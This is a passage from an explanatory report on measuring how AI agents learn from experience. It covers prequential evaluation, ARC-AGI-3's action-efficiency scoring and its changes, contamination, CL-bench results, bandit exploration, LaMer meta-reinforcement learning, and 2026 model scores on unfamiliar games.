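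A low baseline can also make the gain hard to interpret. On the database questions, the stateless version of the top-ranked system often dropped to zero reward, while the stateful version stayed above a floor. Asawa and colleagues attribute the apparent gain to the baseline's failures, not to improvement by the stateful version. They also ran each stateless baseline only once but each stateful version five times, so a single lucky or unlucky baseline run shifts the estimated gain.

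The choice of tasks matters as much as the formula. Unrelated problems give a system nothing to reuse from one to the next, so Asawa and colleagues require tasks to share a hidden structure that earlier tasks reveal and that training could not have supplied. In the database, they abbreviated the column names and stored prices in cents for Electronics but in dollars elsewhere. Their coding task fits this requirement less well because it uses bug reports from two public Python projects, which the models may well have seen in training.

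### Score first, learn afterwards

If an agent receives feedback on a task and then tries the same task again, a better score may reflect nothing more than a remembered answer. Mirtaheri and colleagues avoid this by fixing the order of events. Their agent meets a stream of tasks from one environment, such as bug reports for a single code repository:

1. It makes 16 parallel attempts at the next task, all with the same context and weights.
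2. The tester records the share of attempts that succeeded.
3. Only then may the agent store the attempts or use them to update its weights.
4. The agent may practise further on the same task, but those attempts don't count towards the score.

Each task serves first as a test and then as training material, so the score on task 10 can reflect only what the agent knew at the start and what it learned from tasks 1 to 9. Statisticians call this prequential evaluation, which Mirtaheri and colleagues trace to work by Dawid in 1984. The gain is the agent's average score over the stream minus the stateless baseline's average on the same stream. The tester does not have to set any tasks aside, which helps when an environment has only 21 to 44 tasks, as theirs did.

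The order of the tasks can affect the result. For example, a bug report that involves the central files may help with all the later tasks if it comes early, but it can't help with any if it comes last. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested every method on the same five random orders in each environment.

Since each task appears only once, this protocol measures whether experience helps on later tasks but provides little evidence about forgetting. Asawa and colleagues' poker task partly tests forgetting by bringing back old opponents. One opponent, who calls every bet, plays hands 1 to 20 and returns for hands 51 to 60. An agent that remembers how this opponent plays should do well from hand 51.

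### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience an agent needs by counting its actions, and compares the count with people's. It has no memoryless baseline. The count covers both exploring the game and carrying out the solution, so an agent that quickly forms a correct model of the game uses fewer actions than one that tries everything until something works. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists several resources that an efficient learner might save, including data, time, computation and risk, and calls the choice of a single action count "opinionated".

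The measure is called relative human action efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, the level score is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right).$$

With a human baseline of 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without the square, twice the human count would still earn half credit, which the foundation considered too generous. An agent that takes 9 actions would score 123%, but the cap reduces this to 115%. (The paper prints the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%. Its text gives 115% as the maximum, and *VISTA* (2026), which describes a visual harness for agents, gives the official scorer's formula with the cap applied after squaring.)

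Later levels count for more, because the first is a tutorial that an agent can sometimes finish by chance. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

An agent that completes four of five levels can score at most $(1+2+3+4)/15$, or 66.7%, on a game, however efficiently it plays. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

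The scoring rules changed soon after the launch. In March 2026, the news site The Decoder reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the switch to the median player to 14 April, when the cap on a level score also rose from 100% to 115%. If five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 16 and 20 actions, the baseline is 10 under the old rule and 14 under the new one, so the score of an agent that takes 14 actions rises from 51% to 100%.

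ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the reasons for both changes. In at least one level, players had to guess at an early choice that could rule out the shortest solution, so a very tight baseline partly measured luck. And under the old cap, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could not reach 100%, even after beating it easily on all the others. For example, an agent that scores 80% on level 3 of a five-level game and would earn 115% on the other levels got 96% under the old cap. Under the new one, the surplus from those levels brings it to 100%. ARC Prize put the net effect of both changes at about half a percentage point, far too little to account for the rise in scores during 2026.

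The median covers only players who completed the level, which makes "human level" more demanding than it sounds. For example, only two of 14 players finished the game bp35, so the baseline for its final level comes from those two alone.

To save money, the foundation also stops a model once it reaches five times the human count on a level, when it could earn only 4% for that level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible. But levels come in sequence, so a model that is slow to grasp the basics but quick afterward would be stopped before it could show this on later levels.

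### The computation behind each action

ARC Prize does not count reasoning steps, tool calls or internal retries as actions, so an agent can compute for an hour before pressing a single button and still look efficient. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes SARBLOH, an agent that writes search programs in Python, looks for a complete path through a level and then plays it. In one run on the public games, on the levels it cleared, it used a median of 0.77 times as many actions as humans, and 62% of those levels reached the 115% cap.

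The omission is partly justified for measuring learning. More computation cannot reveal what an unknown button does, so the number of presses tracks how much outside information the agent has used. ARC Prize distinguishes action efficiency, or how much experience an agent needs, from cost efficiency, or how much computation it uses. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, but a run over the 55 semi-private games cost roughly $17,000 to $50,000, depending on the settings. Human testers received about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

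The ARC Prize Foundation had faced this problem with its earlier, non-interactive puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on them within a set budget and 87.5% with far more computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* made cost a required part of any reported result. ARC-AGI-3's leaderboard also plots score against cost.

The cap also gives the same level score to an agent that uses 90% of the human number of actions and one that uses 30%. *VISTA* therefore reports total actions as well, to separate runs that tie on RHAE.

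### When the rules are already in the training data

If the model already knew the rules, a low action count or a high score doesn't show learning. Contamination, the presence of test material in training data, pushes the two measures in opposite directions. A model that had memorised a game would need few actions and get a high RHAE, while a model that had memorised the database's layout would do well without memory and so show little gain.

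Training data can contaminate a test without containing the exact questions. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the earlier ARC puzzles, the foundation found that the model called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. Those are the standard ARC colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. This is good evidence that the training data included a lot of ARC material, but not that it included the answers to private puzzles.

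*ARC-AGI-3* describes how such familiarity could replace adaptation. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles like those in the benchmark and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles cover the likely possibilities so densely that a new puzzle closely resembles one of them. The foundation believes something like this happened with the earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it.

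For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation published only 25 games and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition. It made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones, and it never reports scores on the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Knowledge can also enter through the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In a variant of the public game tr87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness whose designers had worked from a few public games, but in bp35 it scored 0% either way.

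If the games are kept secret, a model can still use its general knowledge of games. The designers tried to make that knowledge less useful by excluding letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and by basing the games on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. RHAE has no term for prior knowledge like the $P$ in Chollet's formula, so it depends on these precautions to limit the effect of that knowledge on scores.

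Even a positive gain may not come from learning a new rule. A few early tasks might only help the model recognise a type of problem it knew from training, much as some models could recognise a classification task from examples with random labels. The gain would be real, but the model might show none on new problems unlike any in its training.

### Changing one thing and watching the response

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, argue that accuracy, written reasoning and action counts do not settle what a system has learned. They propose deliberately changing the task or the evidence and checking whether the system's behaviour responds appropriately. For example, if the container in the game cd82 were recoloured, an agent that understood the game would play much as before. But if ACTION3 flipped the container instead of turning it, the agent should revise its plans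 for ACTION3 and keep using ACTION5 to dip.

The same method can distinguish learning from repeated guessing. Two agents may both fail at first and later succeed, one by using the reason for its failure to correct a specific part of its plan, the other by generating new plans until one works. Kim and Kim would give both agents the same computing budget, vary the feedback, and check whether each agent's next plan changes in the part the feedback concerns. If an agent is only guessing, its plans should not depend on the feedback.

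Asawa and colleagues built a change of this kind into their database task. After question 20, a new column holds the updated Electronics prices, but the old column stays in place. An agent that relies on its notes will keep getting plausible but outdated prices, with no error message. Memory that produced a gain on the first 20 questions can now produce a loss, and a good learner has to discard the outdated fact and keep the rest.

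Such tests are hard to design because changing one thing often changes others. For instance, if the container in cd82 can only flip, some targets may become impossible to reach, and a drop in score would then not measure how well the agent revises its beliefs.

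## Can models learn from new material, and do they look for what they lack?

One way to keep prior knowledge out of a test is to invent the subject. CL-bench, by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) of Tencent and Fudan University, tests learning from supplied text. (It is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench.) Experts wrote 500 sets of material for it, and each set and its tasks took about 20 hours. Some of the material is fiction, such as the legal system of an imaginary country or a made-up programming language. Some alters real facts, so a model that answers from memory will get them wrong. The rest is real but obscure or very recent, such as the manual for a new product.

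The material comes with 1,899 tasks. A model gets the whole text at once, so it doesn't have to search for anything. The text averages about 10,400 tokens and is 65,000 at most, which fits easily into a current context window.

In February 2026, Dou and colleagues reported that ten models, all with reasoning switched on, solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, while its successor, GPT-5.2, solved 18.1%. When the researchers removed the supplied text from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of them. This comparison serves as a stateless baseline and shows that nearly all of GPT-5.1's successes depended on the supplied text.

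### A correct answer that scored zero

In one task, the material is a table of times and positions for an electron spiralling through a magnetic field. The user wants to know the angle at which it entered, to three significant figures. The first steps are to divide the first change in position by the time it took, both across the field ($x$) and along it ($z$):

$$v_x\approx\frac{6.4936\times10^{-5}}{1.4305\times10^{-11}}\approx4.54\times10^{6},\qquad v_z\approx\frac{1.2746\times10^{-4}}{1.4305\times10^{-11}}\approx8.91\times10^{6}.$$

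The speed in the remaining direction is too small to matter, so the angle is $\arctan(4.54/8.91)$, or 27.0°. GPT-5.2 did this calculation and gave the correct answer, but it scored zero.

Experts had written 13 requirements, and a response had to meet all of them to count as a solution. GPT-5.2's response missed two. It used a field along the $z$-axis without giving the reason for that assumption, which is that the electron moves along $z$ at a nearly constant speed. It also did not include the units of the position columns.

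The example also shows a weakness in the no-material comparison. Nobody could find the angle without the table, so the task passes that check, but the table supplies only data, and the physics is in any textbook. A score near zero without the material therefore shows that a task needs the text, but not that it requires learning something new from it. The invented legal systems and languages are better evidence of learning.

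The strict scoring also makes the overall percentages hard to interpret. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, so a model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would meet them all only about 17% of the time. GPT-5.1 did the grading. It agreed with two other models more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 of its gradings judged over 90% of them accurate. That is good for an automatic grader, but even an error rate of a few per cent matters when the scores are this low. Dou and colleagues also have no human baseline. The experts who wrote the material already know the answers, and other people might lack the background to follow it.

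### Ignoring the text and misapplying it

The models did worst in the empirical discovery and simulation category, averaging 11.8%, about six points below the rest. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the need for induction, since a model must find a law in the data instead of applying one stated in the text.

The finer breakdown only partly supports that explanation. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall score. Tasks based on observations and simulated environments lowered the average. Most models solved under 15% of the tasks on mathematical formalisms, even though the text states the rules. Some tasks in the hardest category need no induction. In one, the model has to identify the corporation that an Ontario regulation on elevating devices keeps mentioning. GPT-5.1 identified it but failed the task because it left out required quotations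 and broke a rule about names it couldn't verify.

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type, and a response could have more than one type. Depending on the model, 55–66% of failed responses ignored something relevant in the material, 60–66% misapplied the material, and 33–46% broke a formatting instruction. Higher-scoring models tended to ignore less but misapplied the material about as often as the others.

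More reasoning helped a little. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of tasks at low effort and 23.7% at high effort, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gained 5.7 points. The length of the material mattered more. Most models solved 25–35% of tasks when it was under 4,000 tokens, but only 5–10% when it was over 32,000. Longer texts usually contain more to learn, so length alone may not explain the whole drop.

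*CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion test from the same institutions, used everyday records such as group chats, scattered notes and exercise logs. In April 2026, ten models solved an average of 13.8% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3%. Here success did not depend strongly on text length. In group chats, models often confused who was who, which can happen as easily in a short text as in a long one.

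### Requirements that the question leaves out

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested twelve existing methods on CL-bench. Some retrieved or reorganised parts of the material, while others had the model criticise its draft or write its own checklist. GPT-5.1 at medium effort solved 22.55% of the tasks with a plain prompt and between 19.00% and 23.33% with the methods. Only two methods beat the plain prompt, both by less than a percentage point. Better search should have helped more if the models' main problem were finding the relevant passage.

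These differences are too small to rank the methods. All twelve scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests a sample of 300 tasks. At that size, chance alone typically shifts a score by about 2.4 points. But a method that fixed the main problem should still have shown a clear gain.

Zhong and colleagues propose a different explanation, that a model can find the relevant content but miss a specification. They use this term for a local rule about what makes an answer acceptable. In their example, a model has a 40,000-token text about a stream of numbered events, and the user asks it to log anomalies. A rule somewhere in the text requires the log to contain the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" if a reserved number is missing. A model that spots the gap but describes it in its own words has missed this specification.

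They classified all the requirements in CL-bench. Specifications made up 55.4%, content 22.6%, and the two classifiers disagreed or abstained on the rest. A reader could infer only 23.3% of the specifications from the user's question, but could trace 95.5% to the supplied material, which is good evidence that the graders weren't enforcing private preferences. Search helps so little because the question reveals so few of the specifications. For example, a search for passages relevant to "log anomalies" may well miss a rule about wording.

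GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements in this study but solved under a quarter of the tasks. These figures only partly support Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that most failures are near-misses. The model missed exactly one requirement in 281 tasks, about a fifth of its failures, and three-quarters of those missed requirements were specifications. Passing all 281 tasks would have raised its score to about 37%.

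Their remedy makes the rules explicit before the model answers:

1. The model reads the material and the question and writes a list of everything an acceptable answer must do.
2. It drafts an answer with that list in its context.
3. It checks the draft against each item, looking for violations.
4. It repairs whatever the check found.

With this procedure, GPT-5.1 rose from 22.55% to 28.14%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 16.14% to 22.31%, and the open model Qwen3.5-27B from 14.14% to 19.42%. The model did worse with a list from a different task than with no list, and the gain disappeared when the researchers replaced the list with generic criticism that used the same amount of computation. The improvement therefore came from rules the model had extracted from that text, not just from extra computation.

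When prompted to list the rules, GPT-5.1 covered 94.4% of the specifications that the graders would check, although it never saw the grading criteria. Its final answers met only 81% of all requirements. The model could usually identify the rules, but often failed to follow them all while also solving the problem. *From Context to Skills* (2026) reports a gain of similar size from a related idea. Writing down skills drawn from the material raised the older GPT-4.1's score from 11.1% to 16.5%.

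Few scores are available for later models. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* leaderboard, last updated in June 2026, lists only MiniMax M3, whose developer reported 20.5%. None of these figures covers GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026, so they describe context learning in the first half of the year and may greatly understate what current models can do.

### Two slot machines

Each CL-bench task supplies all the information it requires. In the game cd82, by contrast, an agent can learn what ACTION3 does only by trying it. Acting to get information is called exploration. It competes with exploitation, which means using the best option the agent already knows.

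The standard model of this conflict is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player has a limited number of plays to divide among several machines with unknown chances of paying out. The player can learn about a machine only by playing it.

Suppose a player knows from long experience that machine A pays one coin on half of its plays. The player has tried a new machine, B, only once and lost. With 100 plays left, a player who always picks the machine with the better record will never try B again, because A's average can't realistically fall to B's zero. If B pays one coin on 70% of its plays, that player gives up an average of 0.2 coins per play, or 20 coins over the 100 plays.

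This shortfall is called regret. If $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best machine and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the machine chosen on play $t$, the regret after $T$ plays is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\right).$$

The player doesn't know whether B is better or worse than A. The table shows the regret of three strategies in two possible cases:

| Strategy for 100 plays | If B pays 70% | If B pays 30% |
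|---|---:|---:|
| Always play A | 20 | 0 |
| Alternate between A and B | 10 | 10 |
| Play B 20 times, then keep the better machine | 0 | 4 |

The last row assumes that the player judges B correctly, which happens about 95% of the time after 20 plays. Trying B risks four coins to avoid losing 20. More exploration isn't always better, though. A player who alternates forever collects plenty of information but never uses it, and with only three plays left, a long trial of B would leave no time to benefit from the result.

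To explore well, an agent has to notice that it knows little about an option, judge whether the information is worth what it would take to get, and stop once it has learned enough. Longer reasoning can help with all three, but it can't reveal B's payout.

### Testing whether language models explore

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested language models on bandit problems in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). They put the description of the game and the history of past plays in the prompt, and let the model choose the next play with its weights frozen. This set-up isolates the decision to explore, because the model has no hidden map to reconstruct or long document to read. The experimenter also knows the true payouts, so regret is easy to calculate.

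According to the summary in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the models did not explore reliably without substantial help. Krishnamurthy and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had got transformers to explore, but only by training them on records of reinforcement-learning agents or expert demonstrations from related tasks. This suggests that the architecture was not the obstacle. A model can represent the fact that B has lost once and still have no tendency to try B again.

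Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, before reasoning models became common, so their result can't show what current models do. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes bandit work in which prompting was sometimes enough, but the model sometimes needed an explicit bandit method. An agent with a code tool could run such a method itself, but it would first need to recognise that it faces a bandit problem.

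Bandit problems also leave out much of what makes exploration hard in practice. An agent in a new game may first have to discover that a choice exists, whereas a bandit player can see every machine from the start. In a game, one action may also matter only in combination with another, as turning and dipping do in cd82.

*Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026) tests how well agents learn from experience in unfamiliar environments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached a maximum score of 53.4 with a naive baseline and 64.8 with Reflexion, in which the model writes a comment on each failed attempt and reads it before the next one. The smaller GPT-5 Mini went from 48.7 to 53.5. These gains suggest that recent models can use the results of a failed attempt, but they don't show whether the models chose their actions in order to learn.

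### Making a failed attempt worth something

Jiang and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little reason to explore. It rewards each attempt separately, so an attempt that fails but reveals how the task works earns no reward. Their alternative, LaMer, rewards success over several attempts at the same task. It is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a model across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to each new one.

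Take a puzzle with a hidden mechanism and two ways to approach it. A cautious plan succeeds 30% of the time and reveals nothing. An exploratory plan tests the mechanism, so it succeeds only 10% of the time at first, but after a failure the next attempt succeeds 90% of the time. If only the first attempt counts, the cautious plan wins by 0.3 to 0.1. Now allow a second attempt after a failure, and multiply any reward from it by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The expected rewards are

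$$\text{cautious}=0.3+\gamma(0.7\times0.3)=0.3+0.21\gamma,$$

$$\text{exploratory}=0.1+\gamma(0.9\times0.9)=0.1+0.81\gamma.$$

Exploring wins whenever $\gamma$ is greater than one-third. At 0.6, the value that Jiang and colleagues normally used, it wins by 0.586 to 0.426.

LaMer applies the same calculation to every action in a game:

1. The agent attempts a task. If it succeeds, training moves on to another task.
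2. If it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
3. The game resets to exactly the same starting state, and the agent tries again with its earlier attempts and reflections in context. It gets at most three attempts.
4. The training algorithm credits each action with the later rewards in its own attempt plus the discounted rewards of the attempts that follow. It credits the reflection with the reward of the next attempt.
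5. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions and reflections more likely, and repeats this over many tasks.

The weights stay frozen after training, so the agent adapts to a new task only through what it writes and reads. This resembles in-context learning, where an outer loop trains the weights and an inner loop adapts to the task within the context.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a fully visible warehouse. MineSweeper hides mines under the squares of a grid, and Webshop simulates shopping on a website. LaMer used eight sequences of three attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning used 24 separate attempts, so the amount of training data was equal. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the attempts in a sequence can't run in parallel.

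The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts, with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary method, for comparison:

| Task and training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sokoban, ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper, ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop, ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
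| Webshop, LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, the agent trained with LaMer did worse than the ordinarily trained agent on the first try but later overtook it. The calculation above predicts this pattern for an agent that gives up some immediate success for information. On these two tasks, a user who needs the right result on the first try would be better off with ordinary training.

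On its second attempt, the LaMer agent solved 40% of the MineSweeper boards it had failed at first, compared with 6% for the ordinarily trained agent. But some of this difference could come just from varying its attempts more. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary training made the agent repeat itself more, while LaMer preserved more of the original model's range of behaviour. Independent attempts with a 44.1% chance of success each would solve 83% of boards within three attempts, more than the LaMer agent did, so the rising scores alone don't show that the agent used what it had found out.

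Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment on memory. They trained versions of the agent that could see only the moves from earlier attempts, only the reflections, or both. On MineSweeper, the version with only reflections solved 80.5% within three attempts, compared with 69.5% for only moves and 74.4% for both. On Sokoban, the figures were 56.4%, 34.8% and 55.9%. The results clearly depended on what the agent could read about its earlier failures, and a short conclusion was more useful than the full record of moves. However, reflection had not helped before training. The original Qwen3-4B solved 12.1% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts using Reflexion and 12.9% with a plain prompt.

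The Sokoban gain probably came from the agent correcting its plans, not from exploration in the bandit sense. The whole board is visible, so a player who knows the rules could work out beforehand most of what a failed attempt reveals. Jiang and colleagues turned the model's reasoning mode off during play, and longer reasoning might have caught some of the same mistakes on the first attempt. In MineSweeper, reasoning can't locate a mine when the visible numbers leave two possibilities, so the information from a failed attempt is valuable.

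### Does a habit of exploring carry over?

A fact about one MineSweeper board is useless on the next, so the only thing that could carry over is a way of behaving, such as testing what is uncertain, recording the result and changing the plan. Training might instead teach tricks that work only in the training games, such as which square to click first.

In the first of two transfer tests, Jiang and colleagues made the games harder by adding boxes to Sokoban and mines to MineSweeper. Both agents got worse, but at the hardest settings the LaMer agent still led by about 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on MineSweeper. Because the games and their rules stayed the same, this test shows that the advantage persists at greater difficulty but doesn't show whether it extends to unfamiliar tasks.

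The second test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agents trained on picking up and placing objects, examining them under a light, cleaning them and heating them. They then attempted two kinds of chore that were not in their training. On cooling an object, LaMer scored 81.0% and ordinary reinforcement learning scored 58.1%. On finding and placing two objects, they scored 50.2% and 36.0%.

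These differences are large, but the new chores take place in the same kind of simulated home, and cooling an object is a lot like heating one. LaMer's lead on cooling, 22.9 points, nearly matched its 22.3-point lead on cleaning, which the agents had practised. LaMer may simply have produced a better household agent, whose advantage extended to similar chores. To show that exploration itself transfers, an experiment would need a new environment where the old routines fail and only the habit of testing things could help.

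Jiang and colleagues also claim only that learning transfers to harder versions of the same tasks and to relatively similar domains. They leave agents that adapt to completely new environments as a possibility for later work. A wider range of training environments might help, since no single set of tricks would work in all of them. They cite 2025 work in which Tajwar and colleagues trained models on recorded exploration from diverse environments, but object that learning from recordings limits a model to imitation.

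Even a general habit of exploring could be wrong for the next task, because the best amount of exploration depends on how many attempts remain and how serious a failure would be. Jiang and colleagues found that the best discount was about 0.6 for Sokoban and Webshop but 0.9 for MineSweeper. An agent that has learned to use its first attempt as an experiment would do badly where it gets only one attempt or can't undo a mistake. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, exploratory actions count towards an agent's action total.

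## Can models work out the rules of an unfamiliar game?

In ARC-AGI-3, the collection that includes the game cd82, players get no written rules. They have to act to get evidence, draw the right conclusion from it and use that conclusion to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the full benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%, and by November one had scored 100%.

### How the games work

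The foundation set up a small game studio, whose developers designed 135 games by hand. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the player's view as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt for a language model begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win". The rest covers only how to reply, so the model isn't told what counts as winning.

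Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial. Later levels introduce new mechanics and require the player to combine them with earlier ones. The studio avoided games that only repeated a single mechanic at a larger scale. To check novelty, it treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

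The designers also tried to prevent players from winning by luck. They ran automated players that pressed random buttons for up to a million steps, and aimed for levels that such a player would win no more than once in 10,000 tries. This mattered because agents in an early trial could get through some of the first games by brute force, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). The winning agent in the trial's competition used 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels.

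Finally, the foundation tested the games on people. About ten members of the public tried each candidate game once, without instructions, at a centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished every level. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

### Carrying a symbol across a map

In ls20, one of the 25 public games, the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to another object. The two must match, so the player first has to put the symbol through a series of transformations. A newcomer has none of this information, and has to use all four of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test:

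1. **Exploration.** The player presses keys to find out what moves and what changes the symbol.
2. **Modelling.** Seeing the symbol change once is only an observation. The player needs a rule that predicts what the same move will do to a different symbol.
3. **Goal-setting.** The player has to guess that the symbol should match the other object, perhaps because the two look related, and then test the guess.
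4. **Planning.** Once the player knows the rules, the remaining problem is to find a route that makes the right changes in the right order before reaching the object.

The tutorial level is easy enough to win by chance. The foundation mapped its possible states and calculated that random play has a 1-in-355 chance of winning. The whole game is much harder, and only six of the 13 people who tried it finished all seven levels.

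### From 0.5% to 100%

At the launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. These scores measure action efficiency on the 55 semi-private games, where 100% roughly means matching the median successful player. The next generation did not beat the top score, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. Scores then rose quickly. According to ARC Prize's *Results* page, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July.

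Since September, the foundation has reported two kinds of score. One uses a standard harness, which is the same for every company and lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, using features that the model's developer built for the purpose. The *Results* page doesn't identify the harness used for each score, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives separate standard-harness scores for three of the later models.

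| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads overall.

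Comparing scores across the two columns exaggerates the speed of progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports in September, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the models had used different harnesses. On the standard harness alone, the best score still rose from 0.5% to about 81% in eight months.

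Many models still score low on the games. Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% in September, and Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 2.6% in November. Inkling 2 Small had solved 81.7% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier test, in which a model infers a rule from a few fixed examples. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved a similar share of those puzzles, 83.9%, but scored 72.4% on the games. Skill at inferring rules from fixed examples therefore does not fully explain success in the games, although the two models may also have used different harnesses.

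### Fewer actions than people

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize took these figures from a run with the provider adapter at maximum reasoning effort. The human counts come from first attempts, so they include any actions people spent exploring.

The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because a model might solve a game but explore far more than a person would. Brute-force agents still show this gap. The foundation now describes frontier models as closer to an on-off pattern, where a model that understands the mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

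Comparing action counts favours models over the human testers. Testers earned $5 for each game they finished in a 90-minute session, so they had a reason to play quickly but no reason to limit their key presses. A model can reason at length before every move without adding to its action count. Models also receive each frame as text, which may make exact positions easier to calculate. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-6 Astra needed little experience of each game, but weaker evidence that it is better than people at drawing conclusions from it.

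### Three ways to misunderstand a game

The 160 replays that ARC Prize reviewed help explain why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had scored so low. The models' most common failure was to notice a real effect but draw the wrong conclusion from it about how the game worked, as Opus did with the container in cd82. Opus also scored zero on another game, cn04. By step 23 it had found that it should rotate a shape and then place it, but it then wrongly aimed for complete overlap between the shapes, and by step 60 it was treating changes in the top row as a sign of progress.

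Misleading analogies also badly hurt the models' performance. The models interpreted unfamiliar games as versions of games from their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and scored zero. Once a model settled on an analogy, it used its actions to test controls and objects that the real game did not have. The Bayesian account of in-context learning would predict this for a model that can only choose among known tasks, because the designers had deliberately avoided resemblances to existing games and no known game was the right match.

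The third failure was to win a level without learning the game. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported the active character. That level could be won despite the mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept its assumption, planned to "click each target to fill it", and never recovered. Its score for the game was 2.04%, which under the benchmark's formula means it needed only about a third more actions on the first level than the median successful player. Even an efficient win can therefore be poor evidence of understanding, which is a good reason to give later levels more weight.

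The two models tended to go wrong in different ways. Opus settled on a theory quickly and acted on it confidently, whether or not it was right. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, sometimes including the correct one, but didn't commit to any. In ar25, a game based on mirrored movement, Opus recognised the mirroring by step 4 and cleared the first level. GPT-5.5 also named the mirror effect, but then compared the game with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

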